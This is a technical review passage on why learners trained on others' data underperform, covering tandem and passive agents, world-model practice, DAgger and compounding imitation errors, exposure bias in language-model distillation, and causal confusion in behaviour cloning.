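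An ensemble's data are more varied than a single agent's, and each member generates only a small share of them. The *p%-tandem* design isolates the effect of that small share. Two agents train on the same batches from a shared buffer, with the passive agent playing p% of the episodes and the active agent playing the rest. Coverage can't explain a gap between them, because it is a property of the dataset they share. How off-policy the data are can differ between them, because it also depends on the learner. When p is 10, for example, the active agent generated 90% of the data and the passive agent generated 10%.

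The passive agent did much worse. Its shortfall was about as large as that of the ensemble members, and the two gaps tended to be large in the same games. The ensemble members still did better than this passive agent, even though data from nine other players are probably more off-policy than data from one. Lin and colleagues infer that the wider coverage helped the members, and that the difficulty of learning from others' data had hidden this benefit.

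A 10% share left a large gap here, although a similar share had helped a lot in the mixing experiment. Even there, 10% only narrowed the gap, and the passive agent probably had far more play of its own to draw on. Another test by Lin and colleagues suggests that the amount of the learner's own experience matters. Half the time, they trained each ensemble member only on transitions it had generated, so its own data made up at least half of its training. The members did no better. They were repeating their own experience more often without collecting more, so they had no new evidence about their latest mistakes.

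### Agents that practise in a learned model

Chen and colleagues tested whether an agent depends less on its own experience if it learns how its environment works. One might expect so, since a door opens the same way whoever pushes it. They used DreamerV3, which trains a *world model* to predict the results of actions and then trains its policy on trajectories that this model simulates. Their 31 tasks included simulated walking, robotic manipulation and simple games.

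In each task, an active agent played for a million steps, and two passive agents then trained on its experience. The tandem agent started from different random weights and trained on the same batches as the active agent, in the same order. The full-record agent could sample from the active agent's complete record from the start. It often learned faster at first because it saw successful trajectories straight away. Both passive agents generally ended up behind the active one, and the tandem agent usually did worse than the full-record agent.

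One task was a maze in which a ball had to travel from the top left to the bottom right, and only the active agent solved it. The experimenters divided the maze into cells and counted how often each appeared in the data. The median cell had 650 visits along the trained active agent's route, 54.5 along the full-record agent's route, and 37 along the tandem agent's. In one unfamiliar region, the full-record agent's world model represented the ball as near the goal when it was still far away.

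Both passive agents were already heading in a poor direction while they were still in familiar states. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the simulated practice. If the world model wrongly predicts a reward somewhere, training makes the policy more likely to go there. An active agent then visits the place and collects data that correct the model. A passive agent never collects those data, so its policy continues to train on the false reward.

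The experimenters tested whether the world model explained the whole performance gap by giving the tandem agent an exact copy of the active agent's model at every training step, so that only the policies differed. The gap almost vanished in Hopper Hop, a task for a one-legged robot, but remained large in a task for a four-legged robot. A model corrected by one agent's experience may still be wrong about actions that only the other agent tends to choose.

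The experimenters then let the full-record agent collect 2,000 steps of its own at regular intervals. When this added 10% to the data, the agent generally reached the active agent's performance. They also tried an adaptive schedule, in which the agent collected another 2,000 steps if the world model's error on the agent's own test runs was more than 1.35 times its error on recorded trajectories. This worked about as well and added only 5.67% to the data on average, ranging from nothing in two tasks to about 20% in one that required a robot arm to reach a target.

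The figure of about 6% excludes the steps the agent played to decide when to collect data. It played four test episodes every 5,000 steps, or 800 episodes in a million steps. At 500 steps per episode, that is 400,000 steps of play, compared with fewer than 60,000 that entered the training data. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this extra play and suggest testing less often. Their result shows that a learner can manage with little training data of its own, but doesn't show that it could do so without the extra play.

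### Where the remedies fail

Adding a very small amount of self-generated data can hurt performance. When Chen and colleagues added only 1%, performance fluctuated strongly in several tasks, and in some the agent did worse than with none. They suggest that the agent improved after each addition and then overfitted to the old data before the next. The few new trajectories may also have been too unusual for the world model to learn from properly.

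A learner can also fail if it relies only on its own recent data. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026) studies agents that first learn from a fixed dataset and then start to act. If they discard the old dataset, their new buffer at first contains only a narrow range of recent experience. Agents that kept using behaviour cloning on this buffer were in effect copying themselves. Their behaviour became less varied, which made the next data narrower and damaged their value estimates. Switching off the cloning when the agents began to act prevented this collapse.

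Keeping the old data does not always prevent collapse either. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports that keeping it raised average final success across four manipulation tasks from 67% to 85%, but hardly changed the paper's measure of collapse, which was 0.50 with the old data and 0.51 without.

Passive learners can also be trained on exploratory data. Chen and colleagues had an agent seek out situations where several models' predictions differed, then trained passive agents on its record. The passive agents mostly did as well as their active counterpart or better. This comparison favors them, because the counterpart's task policy had not chosen the data either. In some tasks, however, they also matched an agent that had learned by pursuing the task itself.

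This approach failed on harder tasks, such as running on four legs or picking up and placing an object, because much of the exploration had nothing to do with the goal. Rewarding the data-collecting agent for both exploration and success worked better, but the best weight for exploration varied from 0.5 for running to 0.9 for picking and placing. Expert data had too little exploration. Passive agents trained only on the later, more successful half of a record did worse than those trained on an equally large sample of the whole record.

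In Lin and colleagues' ensembles, larger buffers narrowed the gap for two of the simulated robots, Humanoid and Walker, but a gap remained for a third, Ant. The gap also mostly persisted in the four Atari games tested. A larger buffer keeps more old experience, but the proportion from each member stays the same.

Sharing layers among the members improved each one but also made them more alike, so voting helped less. Lin and colleagues therefore kept the networks separate and gave each one the extra task of learning the other members' value estimates. On Humanoid with a small buffer, this reduced the gap from roughly 3,000 points to about 500. The extra task added almost nothing when the members already shared layers. Two other methods of improving what the networks learn about situations brought no clear benefit, though they were tested only briefly.

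### Own data or the right data

A result from the theory of offline learning helps explain why self-generated data are useful. Let *f* be the learner's action values and π_f the policy that always takes the action *f* rates highest. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) gives a limit on the shortfall, meaning how much less total reward this policy can expect than the best one:

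$$\text{shortfall}\;\le\;\frac{U+O}{1-\gamma}$$

Both *U* and *O* compare *f* with its target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. *U*, for underestimation, is the average amount by which *f* is below its target over the situations and actions that the best policy encounters. *O*, for overestimation, is the average amount by which *f* is above its target over those that the learned policy encounters. If the robot overrates the side door by 20, the error adds to *O* in proportion to how often the robot goes through that door, so the same error about a door it never approaches adds nothing.

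The data should therefore cover both the best policy and the policy the learner will end up with. Nobody knows the final policy before training, so one solution is to cover every policy the learner might adopt. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) notes that algorithms typically need this broad coverage when they have no built-in protection against overestimation. With such protection, the data need only cover one good policy well for the learner to do at least as well as that policy. An active learner can instead collect data wherever its current policy leads.

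According to *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, passive and active data collection are similarly effective in one-step problems. Whoever collects the data can try each action often enough. When actions lead to new situations, it is much harder to collect data that covers everything a future learner might do.

On this account, a learner's performance depends on whether the data cover the situations and actions that its policy leads to. Who generated the data matters only through its effect on that coverage. Ostrovski and colleagues reach a similar view in their appendix, after their forked agents collapsed on data that matched only the agents' starting policy.

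Self-generated data also goes out of date when training language models. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) trains a model on its own text to shorten its reasoning. When the model wrote new text for every update, its answers became much shorter without losing accuracy. In a second version, which replaced the text only seven times over the equivalent of 350 updates, the answers became only a little shorter and accuracy fell substantially.

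Broad coverage doesn't help much if it misses the relevant cases. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) trained language models on pairs of responses in which one was better than the other. The offline models learned from a fixed set of pairs. The online models wrote new responses throughout training, and a separate model trained on the same fixed set judged them. On all four datasets, the online models did better for a given amount of change from their starting point. Neither the breadth of the offline data nor the quality of the responses could explain the gap on its own. Offline training improved when the responses resembled what the model would have written at the start.

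A robot experiment in *RECALL* (2026) also suggests that where demonstrations are collected matters more than how many there are. The robots were trained on demonstrations of how to recover from situations in which their policy was uncertain. They succeeded 72.4% of the time when trained on demonstrations from only the first uncertain moment of a run, and 68.4% of the time when trained on a larger set from every uncertain moment, a difference that could be due to chance.

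Other agents' data can also contain something the learner would not have found alone. In *Sharing is Caring*, Amico, Andrade and colleagues (2025) trained eight small language models by reinforcement learning on puzzles and arithmetic. Each model learned either from its own answers to eight questions per round or from a mix in which other models' answers replaced some of its own.

| Questions with own answers | Questions with others' answers | Total reward, all eight models |
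|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 562 |
| 6 | 2 | 854 |
| 4 | 4 | 1,093 |
| 2 | 6 | 946 |

The comparison with no sharing is not quite fair, because models that shared could discard uninformative answers from the common pool before choosing, while the others had to use everything they wrote. That difference doesn't explain why the reward fell when the number of own answers dropped from four to two. Performance with two own answers also swung up and down during training. Amico and colleagues think that weaker models' answers were holding back the stronger models, and that the common pool got worse because each model drew so much from it and contributed so little. The benefit of sharing fits a point in the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) that practice on a model's own output can correct its mistakes but doesn't readily introduce behaviour the model never produces.

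### When a learner needs none of its own

In some conditions, a passive language model can match the active one without any data of its own. Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, saved every response a model wrote during reinforcement learning, then repeated the same updates on a fresh copy of the original model, using the same responses in the same order. In principle the copy should have followed an identical path, but its score on a set of mathematics problems rose at first and then fell almost to zero within 100 steps. A standard correction for off-policy data delayed the collapse until about step 600.

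The cause lies in how these methods use reward. They raise the probability of responses that score above the average for a prompt and lower the probability of those below it. Let π be the model that wrote the responses, π⁺ the distribution of its correct responses, and π̂ the copy. For a given prompt, the repeated update increases a positive multiple of

$$-\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi^{+}\,\|\,\hat\pi\right)\;+\;\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi\right)$$

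where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero for two identical distributions and grows as they become more different. The first term pulls the copy towards the correct responses. The second, which comes from subtracting the average, pushes it away from the model that wrote them. This push is zero as long as the two models are identical. Tiny numerical differences are enough to start it, and it then makes them larger.

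Sheng and colleagues next ignored the rewards and used supervised fine-tuning on all the responses, right and wrong. This training reduces the second divergence instead of increasing it. With one update per batch, in the original order, the copy followed the active model's progress over 1,000 steps. The average gap between the two models on four benchmarks was between 0.2 and 1.1 percentage points.

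Often the copy didn't need the whole history. On a set of logic puzzles, the original model scored 71.9 points below the trained one, and repeated training on the last batch alone reduced the gap to 0.9. A smaller model needed about the last 50 batches for a similar result on school mathematics. When the copy trained on the batches in reverse order, its mathematics score rose from 57% to 70% within 100 updates, then fell back to 57% as it reached the older responses. The copy becomes about as good as the version of the model that generated the data it last trained on, so it can gain the active model's improvement but can't go beyond it.

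A student that learns from logs can sometimes beat online training. *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) reports that a student replaying recorded expert trajectories outscored online reinforcement learning on reasoning problems by 9.8 points with one attempt per problem and by 1.4 points with 32. The student had other advantages. Its full version used 1,536 samples per step, compared with 576 for the online runs, and its training method also helped, since it did better than a student trained on the same logs with plain supervised fine-tuning.

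## Small copying errors that build up over a long task

Behaviour cloning avoids the wrong value estimates that ruined many passive agents, but its small copying errors can build up. A clone trains only on situations the teacher reached, and in use its own actions determine which situation comes next. Suppose a robot copies a driver who always kept to the middle of the corridor. One slightly wrong turn takes it to the wall, where the logs contain no examples. Its next action is then little better than a guess, and may take it even further from anything the driver did.

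### How much one mistake can cost

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of such mistakes can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose the task has *T* steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and let *J* be a policy's expected total cost. Let ε be the clone's error rate, meaning how often it would choose a different action from the teacher, averaged over the situations the teacher visits. For a teacher π* and a clone π̂,

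$$J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi^{*})+T^{2}\varepsilon$$

The reasoning is short if the teacher always takes the same action in the same situation. Until its first mistake, the clone has done exactly what the teacher would have done, so it is still in situations that the teacher visits. If its error rate there is ε_t at step *t*, the chance that its first mistake comes at that step is at most ε_t. The error rate gives no information about what the clone does afterwards, so in the worst case every step from *t* onwards costs 1. There are *T* − *t* + 1 of these steps, which limits the extra cost to

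$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\;T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\;=\;T\cdot T\varepsilon$$

With an error rate of 0.001 per step and a task of 100 steps, if the first mistake ruins everything after it, the sum on the left is 0.001 × (100 + 99 + … + 1), or about 5 bad steps. (This slightly overcounts, since a run can have only one first mistake, and the exact figure is 4.9.) If the robot corrects every mistake immediately, so that each affects a single step, the expected number of bad steps is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1.

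| Steps in the task | Bad steps if mistakes are corrected at once | Bad steps if the first mistake ruins the rest | Upper bound, T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

Doubling the task from 100 to 200 steps doubles the expected number of steps lost to correctable mistakes but nearly quadruples the number lost to fatal ones. The bound is about twice the exact figure for 100 steps because it also covers cases where mistakes are concentrated early in the task. For example, an average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps could mean a 10% chance of a mistake at the first step and no chance of one later. A fatal mistake at the first step loses all 100 steps, so the expected loss is 10 steps.

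### Asking the teacher about the student's own mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound that can grow in proportion to the length of the task instead of its square. Here ε is the student's error rate in the situations that the student itself reaches:

$$J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi^{*})+u\,T\varepsilon$$

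The new quantity, *u*, is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. The proof starts with a run that the teacher controls throughout, then gives the student the first step, then the first two, and so on until the student controls the whole run. Each additional step given to the student adds at most *u* times the chance that student and teacher disagree at that step. Over all *T* steps, this adds at most *uT*ε.

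If the teacher could steer the robot away from the wall within two steps, *u* is small. If the robot can fall down a staircase at the start, *u* may be as large as *T*, and the bound is quadratic again. A small *u* is not enough on its own, because the student must also know how to recover. A clone that very rarely makes mistakes in the middle of the corridor can still make them very often at the wall.

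*DAgger*, short for Dataset Aggregation, is Ross and colleagues' method for lowering the error rate in the situations the student reaches. In the first round, the teacher chooses the actions and the student learns to copy them. In each later round, the student chooses the actions, and the teacher labels every situation the student reached with the action it would have taken. The student then retrains on all the data collected so far. After the last round, the experimenters keep the version that does best in validation. If the robot hits the wall in one round, the next training set includes what the teacher would do at the wall. The teacher can also choose some of the actions in early rounds, so that an unskilled student does not fill the dataset with situations a better one would never reach.

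After a number of rounds roughly proportional to *uT*, at least one version of the student has an extra cost of at most *uT*ε plus a constant, where ε is the lowest average error that any single policy available to the student could achieve over all the rounds. The bound is therefore useful only if mistakes are recoverable and the student can copy the teacher in all the situations it reaches. Someone must also be able to ask the teacher about any of those situations, so old logs alone are not enough. The proof assumes that the training loss is strongly convex, and so has a single lowest point, but neural networks don't satisfy this assumption.

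Ross and colleagues tested DAgger with simple linear models. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a human steered a kart around a track floating in space. A model trained to copy the human kept falling off the track. More demonstrations did not help, because most of the human's laps were nearly the same and none showed how to recover from the model's mistakes. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with one lap of data collected per round, the kart no longer fell off.

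For Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. It always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so its clone had no examples of what to do when right next to one and often got stuck there. The DAgger student got stuck too, but it learned how to get free from the teacher's labels for those moments. Letting the teacher take a shrinking share of the actions helped slightly, probably because the early data contained fewer examples of Mario standing against the same wall.

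DAgger helped less in a test on handwritten words, where each letter's image provided most of the information the program needed and the program's previous guess was only a small part of the input. DAgger identified 85.5% of letters correctly, compared with 83.6% for ordinary cloning and 82% for a program that ignored the previous letter.

### When the length of the task stops mattering

The main reply to the quadratic bound came from Foster, Block and Misra in 2024. They showed that, under certain assumptions, a clone can match its teacher equally well however long the task is. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the result for text. The student trains with the *log loss*, the loss used in supervised fine-tuning, on *n* texts written by the teacher. If one of the models the student could become is identical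 to the teacher, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$D_{H}^{2}\;\le\;\frac{2\log\left(|\Pi|/\delta\right)}{n}$$

Here |Π| is the number of models the student could become, and *D_H*, the Hellinger distance, measures how differently the student and teacher distribute probability over whole texts. If every text gets a score between 0 and 1, the student's expected score is at most *D_H* below the teacher's. With a million possible models, 10,000 texts and δ = 0.05, the distance is at most 0.058, so the student's expected score is at most 5.8 percentage points lower, whether the texts contain 100 tokens or 10,000.

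This doesn't contradict the earlier bound, which takes the error rate per step as given. The log loss adds up over all the tokens in a text, so lowering it fits the student to the probability of the whole text. A longer text also contains more examples, and a student that uses the same network at every position can learn from all of them. With a deterministic teacher, the result limits the chance of making any mistake in a whole run. If this chance is about 1%, the average error rate is about 0.0001 per step over 100 steps, but only 0.00001 over 1,000. A failed run can still waste more steps in a longer task, so the total number of wasted steps may grow with length, but not with its square. Foster and colleagues found that the log loss depends less on length than other standard losses, such as the squared error or a simple count of mistakes.

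The most doubtful assumption is that the student could become identical to the teacher. Rohatgi and colleagues say this may fail when distilling a powerful teacher into a weaker student. They construct problems in which some model available to the student is within a squared distance of ε² of the teacher, but training with the log loss picks a model whose squared distance is on the order of ε²*H*, up to a fixed limit, where *H* is the length of the text in tokens. Ignoring constants, a best possible squared distance of 0.0001 would become 0.1 for a text of 1,000 tokens.

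Other training objectives can help, but only up to a point. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that errors grow this way in the worst case for any method that adds up a separate loss for each token, even if it collects data interactively as DAgger does. A statistical method that compares whole sequences avoids the growth, so the data contain enough information to prevent it. But that method takes too much computation to use in practice, and under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient method can do much better than the token-by-token ones, even for a simplified class of language models. These are worst-case results, and an actual small student may do much better.

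### Copying actions on a continuous scale

The reply also assumes that a student can learn to choose exactly the teacher's action. This is unrealistic for a robot that steers by a continuous angle. If the teacher turns by 10 degrees and the student by 10.01, they have chosen different actions, so a student that is always slightly off has an error rate of 100%.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, asked whether being almost right is good enough. They studied systems that seem very forgiving, in which the effects of any disturbance die out quickly, both under the teacher's control and with no control at all. Even so, they found problems in which the clone's error in use is at least a constant multiple of

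$$1.05^{H}\times(\text{error on the teacher's data})$$

up to a fixed limit, where *H* is the number of steps. The factor 1.05^*H* is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200.

The proof uses two possible versions of the system, each with its own teacher. Each teacher keeps its own system stable but would make the other one unstable, and the demonstrations are too few to show which version the student has. The student could avoid instability by doing nothing, since both systems settle down when left alone, but then it would not be copying the teacher. If it copies the teacher closely, it will make one of the two systems unstable, and small errors in that system will grow exponentially.

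The result covers any method that learns only from the demonstrations, including offline reinforcement learning with known rewards, as long as the learned policy is smooth, looks only at the current situation and adds the same amount of randomness in every situation. It may not hold for more complicated policies. In *action chunking*, the robot plans several actions at once and carries them out before looking again. A *diffusion policy* uses a generative model to propose actions, and its randomness can vary with the situation. In simulations of a system built to be difficult, ordinary cloning accumulated large errors, a diffusion policy did better, and adding action chunking improved it further. Doing nothing caused larger errors at first, but it eventually beat all of them because its errors did not build up.

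Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations also protect a plain clone from errors that build up. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) shows that adding random noise to the teacher's actions can provide this range, because the record then includes the teacher's corrections after each small disturbance. In the problems it studies, a student can copy the teacher almost perfectly without the repeated access to the teacher that DAgger requires.

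Without such coverage, the problem is worse if the system may be unstable when left alone. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that errors can then grow exponentially, whatever policy or algorithm the student uses.

### Exposure bias in text

A language model chooses from a fixed list of tokens, so the result about continuous actions does not apply to it directly. But it too has to continue from its own mistakes. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen, in which a model learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but in use has to rely on its own previous prediction. With an error rate of 0.001, his formula gives about 4.7 wrong answers in 100 items, compared with 0.1 if the model always received the correct previous item. The formula fits a sequence of identical yes-or-no answers, each of which the model copies from the one before. A copying error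 makes every later answer wrong until a second copying error switches them back.

For language models, this mismatch between training and use is called *exposure bias*. Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, define it for distillation by comparing the student with its teacher on two kinds of text. Let *s* be a prompt together with the tokens written so far, and let ℓ(*s*) measure how far the student's probabilities for the next token diverge from the teacher's. Then

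$$\mathrm{EB}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\theta}\big[\ell(s)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_T}\big[\ell(s)\big]$$

where *d_θ* is the distribution of beginnings that the student writes and *d_T* the distribution of those that the teacher writes. If the average divergence is 0.10 on the teacher's text and 0.16 on the student's own, the exposure bias is 0.06. It can even be negative, for instance if the student writes repetitive text that both models find easy to continue.

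*Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) measures how the mismatch changes over the course of a response, using models that handle images as well as text. For 1,000 held-out examples with responses of more than 100 tokens, it adds up the divergence token by token, once with the reference response as context and once with the student's own. The gap between the two totals widened as the responses got longer. Errors compound only if the gap per token grows, and this result doesn't prove that it does, because a small, constant gap per token would also widen the gap between the totals.

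*DistillLens* (Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues, 2026) uses another measure, taken from earlier work, that expresses the extra error as a percentage of the error on given text. If the total divergence is 20 on given text and 25 on the student's own text, the excess is 25%. Both measures show how far the student and teacher differ, not how many answers the student gets wrong. The teacher's predictions may also be a poor standard for how to continue strange text that it would never have written.

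### When an early wrong token matters

Wang and colleagues wanted to explain why training on a mixture of the teacher's full probabilities and single tokens sampled from them gave better students than training on the probabilities alone. This was puzzling because the full probabilities contain more information than the sampled tokens. The mixture made students match the teacher less closely on the teacher's own text, but it still helped because it reduced exposure bias by more than it worsened this match.

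To explain the reduction, they ask what happens if the teacher writes a text but has to use a particular token *a* at one point *s*, then continues as usual. The resulting increase in the student's average divergence, divided by how often the teacher reaches that point, is the local risk κ(*a*|*s*). Exposure bias is then at most the average, over the teacher's text, of

$$\sum_a \kappa(a\,|\,s)\,\big|\pi_\theta(a\,|\,s)-\pi_T(a\,|\,s)\big|$$

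plus a term that depends on the square of the differences in probability. The quantity κ resembles *u* in the linear bound, since both describe one wrong choice followed by the teacher's normal behaviour. But *u* is a single worst case for the whole task, whereas κ differs from token to token.

Points where the total risk over all possible tokens is above a chosen threshold are called *bridges*, and the others *gardens*. The choice between a plus and a minus sign in a calculation is a bridge, because the wrong sign can ruin everything that follows. The choice between "great" and "excellent" in a friendly reply is a garden, because it usually makes no difference. Suppose the student gives the wrong sign 2 percentage points too much probability, and its κ is 50. This adds 0.02 × 50 = 1 to the sum. A difference of 20 points on an adjective with a κ of 0.1 is ten times larger but adds only 0.02,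 which is fifty times less.

According to Wang and colleagues, training on sampled tokens concentrates the student's probability on a few safe choices, which helps on bridges, while training on full probabilities keeps its choices varied, which suits gardens. They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter student and a 7-billion-parameter teacher, both from the Qwen2.5 family, and averaged the scores on four reasoning benchmarks.

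| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 44.4 |
| Teacher's full probabilities | 51.9 |
| Sampled tokens | 52.5 |
| Fixed mixture | 53.6 |
| Mixture with an added risk penalty | 55.2 |
| Teacher | 66.3 |

Full probabilities sometimes work better than sampled tokens. For a Llama student with 1 billion parameters, full probabilities gave an average of 23.3 and sampled tokens gave 16.4. The mixture with the risk penalty again did best, at 26.3.

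The evidence that bridges explain these gains is less direct. Wang and colleagues could calculate κ exactly only in small artificial problems, where it was highest at points that decided the meaning. For real language models, some of their methods used the teacher's confidence instead, giving sampled tokens more weight where the teacher was sure of the next token. Reversing this rule made the students worse, which supports the explanation. But confidence and risk can differ, as when a teacher is almost certain that "America" follows "the United States of", even though a slip there rarely spoils the rest of an answer. The threshold between bridges and gardens also depends on the task and the model, and κ changes as the student learns.

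### How large the effect is in current models

The AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in 2023 that if each token has a probability *e* of being wrong, independently of the others, then a text of *n* tokens is entirely correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. For *e* = 0.001, this is 37% for 1,000 tokens and about 1 in 22,000 for 10,000 tokens.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) answers that the errors are not independent, because a language model can look back at everything it has written. It also cites observations that the error rate sometimes falls partway through a text. Under LeCun's formula, a model that solves 90% of problems with 10,000-token solutions could get only about one token in 95,000 wrong. More probably, such a model makes many mistakes, but most are recoverable in the terms of the linear bound, because they do no harm or the model corrects them later.

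Researchers disagree about the size of the effect. *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?* (2026) summarises earlier work linking exposure bias to invented content in machine translation when the text differs from the training material. It also summarises researchers' doubts about how much exposure bias matters in open-ended writing.

Sheng and colleagues matched a teacher model by supervised fine-tuning of a student on the teacher's saved responses, a result that fits the theory of Foster and colleagues. The student started from the same weights as its teacher, so it could represent the teacher, and errors did not build up enough to do much damage.

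A small student with a large teacher doesn't have this advantage, and its errors may grow with length. In the Qwen2.5 experiment, the fixed mixture scored 1.7 points higher than the teacher's probabilities alone, and the best method scored 3.3 points higher. These gains don't measure the full effect of exposure bias, because the methods remove only part of it. The best student was still 11 points below its teacher, but some of that gap may come from the limited capacity of a model less than half the teacher's size.

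## What a record of behaviour leaves out

A log of a teacher's behaviour usually records what the teacher did but not why. The student may copy the right actions for the wrong reason, or the teacher's reason may depend on something that only the teacher could see. Adding more logs of the same kind often doesn't help, because they lack the same information.

### Causal confusion

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive by copying a human driver. The camera image includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the network learns to brake when the light is on. An identical network that cannot see the dashboard learns to brake for pedestrians, and it drives well. The first network suffers from *causal confusion*, because it treats an effect of braking as the cause.

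Training may not correct the mistake because it causes few errors on the recorded data. Say the driver brakes once a minute for three seconds, the camera takes ten frames a second, and the data pair each frame with the driver's next action. A network that brakes only when the light is on makes two errors a minute, one when the driver starts braking and one when the driver releases the brake. That is 2 errors in 600 frames, or 0.3%. The rate would be the same for a year of recordings as for an hour. But when this network drives, the light is off at the start, so the network never brakes.

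De Haan and colleagues tested the effect on Hopper, on a task where a car must rock its way up a hill, and on three Atari games. Some clones saw the previous action, while others saw either random noise in its place or the ordinary game screen. The clones that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to match the others, or never matched them. In Pong, they predicted the teacher's actions on held-out data better than the other clones but scored lower when they played.

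De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier driving experiment, set in a realistic video game, that shows the same pattern. A clone that could see the car's recent path predicted held-out demonstrations better than one that couldn't, but it covered about half the distance and needed more than twice as many interventions. A good score on held-out demonstrations therefore doesn't show that a student has learned the right reasons for the demonstrator's actions, since the misleading clue is just as reliable there as in the training data.

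*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the tendency to repeat the previous action the *copycat problem*. In a related fault, driving networks that receive the car's speed as input learn that a stopped car stays stopped. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that some researchers blame such failures on the mismatch between the situations the teacher and the student encounter, and deny that causal confusion is involved. The two explanations are compatible, because the brake light reliably indicates braking while the human drives but is useless as a guide once the network is driving.

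DAgger can help, since the teacher would label a scene with a pedestrian "brake" even with the light off, but it may need a great many labels. De Haan and colleagues instead trained one network to act on any subset of its inputs, then tried different subsets and kept the one that earned the most reward. On Hopper and the hill task this took tens of episodes. They also tried choosing the subset by asking the teacher what to do in situations where different subsets led to different actions. This took far fewer questions than DAgger but did not work on the Atari games.

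Other remedies supply some of the missing information about why the agent acted as it did. *GABRIL* (2025) adds a record of where the human was looking. The copycat paper's method needs only the logs, but its designers already knew which input was misleading. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, nobody has shown that a fix for one of these faults also works for another.

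### Teachers that can see more than their students

Sometimes the right reason is not among the student's inputs at all. Suppose a pillar divides a corridor into two lanes, one of which is blocked further on. The left and right lanes are blocked equally often. The teacher has a map that shows the open lane, and it steers 30 degrees left or right accordingly. The student sees only the pillar. If it learns a steering angle *a* by minimising the average squared difference from the teacher's angle, it minimises

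$$\tfrac12(a+30)^2+\tfrac12(a-30)^2=a^2+900$$

The minimum is at *a* = 0, which takes the student straight into the pillar. Suppose getting through earns 10 points, a blocked lane earns 0, and a collision loses 10. The student could also stop and look round the pillar, which loses 1 point.

| What the student does | Left lane open | Right lane open | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always steers left | 10 | 0 | 5 |
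| Always steers right | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Steers at the average angle | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Looks first, then steers | 9 | 9 | 9 |

A student that copies the teacher's probabilities instead of its average angle will steer left half the time and score 5. The best policy is to look first, but the logs contain no examples of looking because a teacher with a map doesn't need to look. More logs can't remove the 900 from the formula. DAgger doesn't help either, because the teacher would still use the map to label the situations the student encounters.

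One solution is to change the teacher. Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, train the two together and give the teacher π_T a penalty wherever its choices differ from those of the student π_S. It maximises the expected value of

$$r(s,a)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_T(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_S(\cdot|s)\big)$$

In one experiment, the shortest route to a goal led through a maze of lava. Only the teacher could tell lava from safe ground. Students trained by cloning or DAgger failed. With the penalty, the teacher learned to walk round the maze, and its student reached the goal in every test.

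They also trained small drones to avoid obstacles. The teacher knew the distance to every obstacle, while the student had only a camera with a limited view. All the teachers succeeded more than 98% of the time, but students managed only 5% with cloning and 8% with DAgger. The new method reached 46%, and its teacher learned to point the camera in the direction of flight. Much of the gain didn't depend on adapting the teacher, though, since a version in which the student did not influence the teacher reached 38%, thanks partly to layers that the two networks shared. Adapting the teacher made a bigger difference when a robot arm had to open a drawer, raising success from 61% to 88%.

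### Mistaking one's own action for evidence

A student without the teacher's information can also draw false conclusions from its own actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens that box. A model trained on these events learns, correctly, that the box the expert opens contains the prize. When the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random, treats the choice as if the expert had made it, and predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half.

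Ortega and colleagues call this *self-delusion*. Let θ be the hidden fact, *a* the action and *o* the result. The first line below is the update that the deluded model makes, and the second is the correct one:

$$P(\theta\,|\,a,o)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\,P(a\,|\,\theta)\,P(o\,|\,\theta,a)$$
$$P(\theta\,|\,\mathrm{do}(a),o)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\,P(o\,|\,\theta,a)$$

The term "do" marks an action that the model chose itself. The correct update leaves out P(a|θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ would choose *a*. The model chose without access to θ, so only the result of its action, not the choice itself, is evidence about θ.

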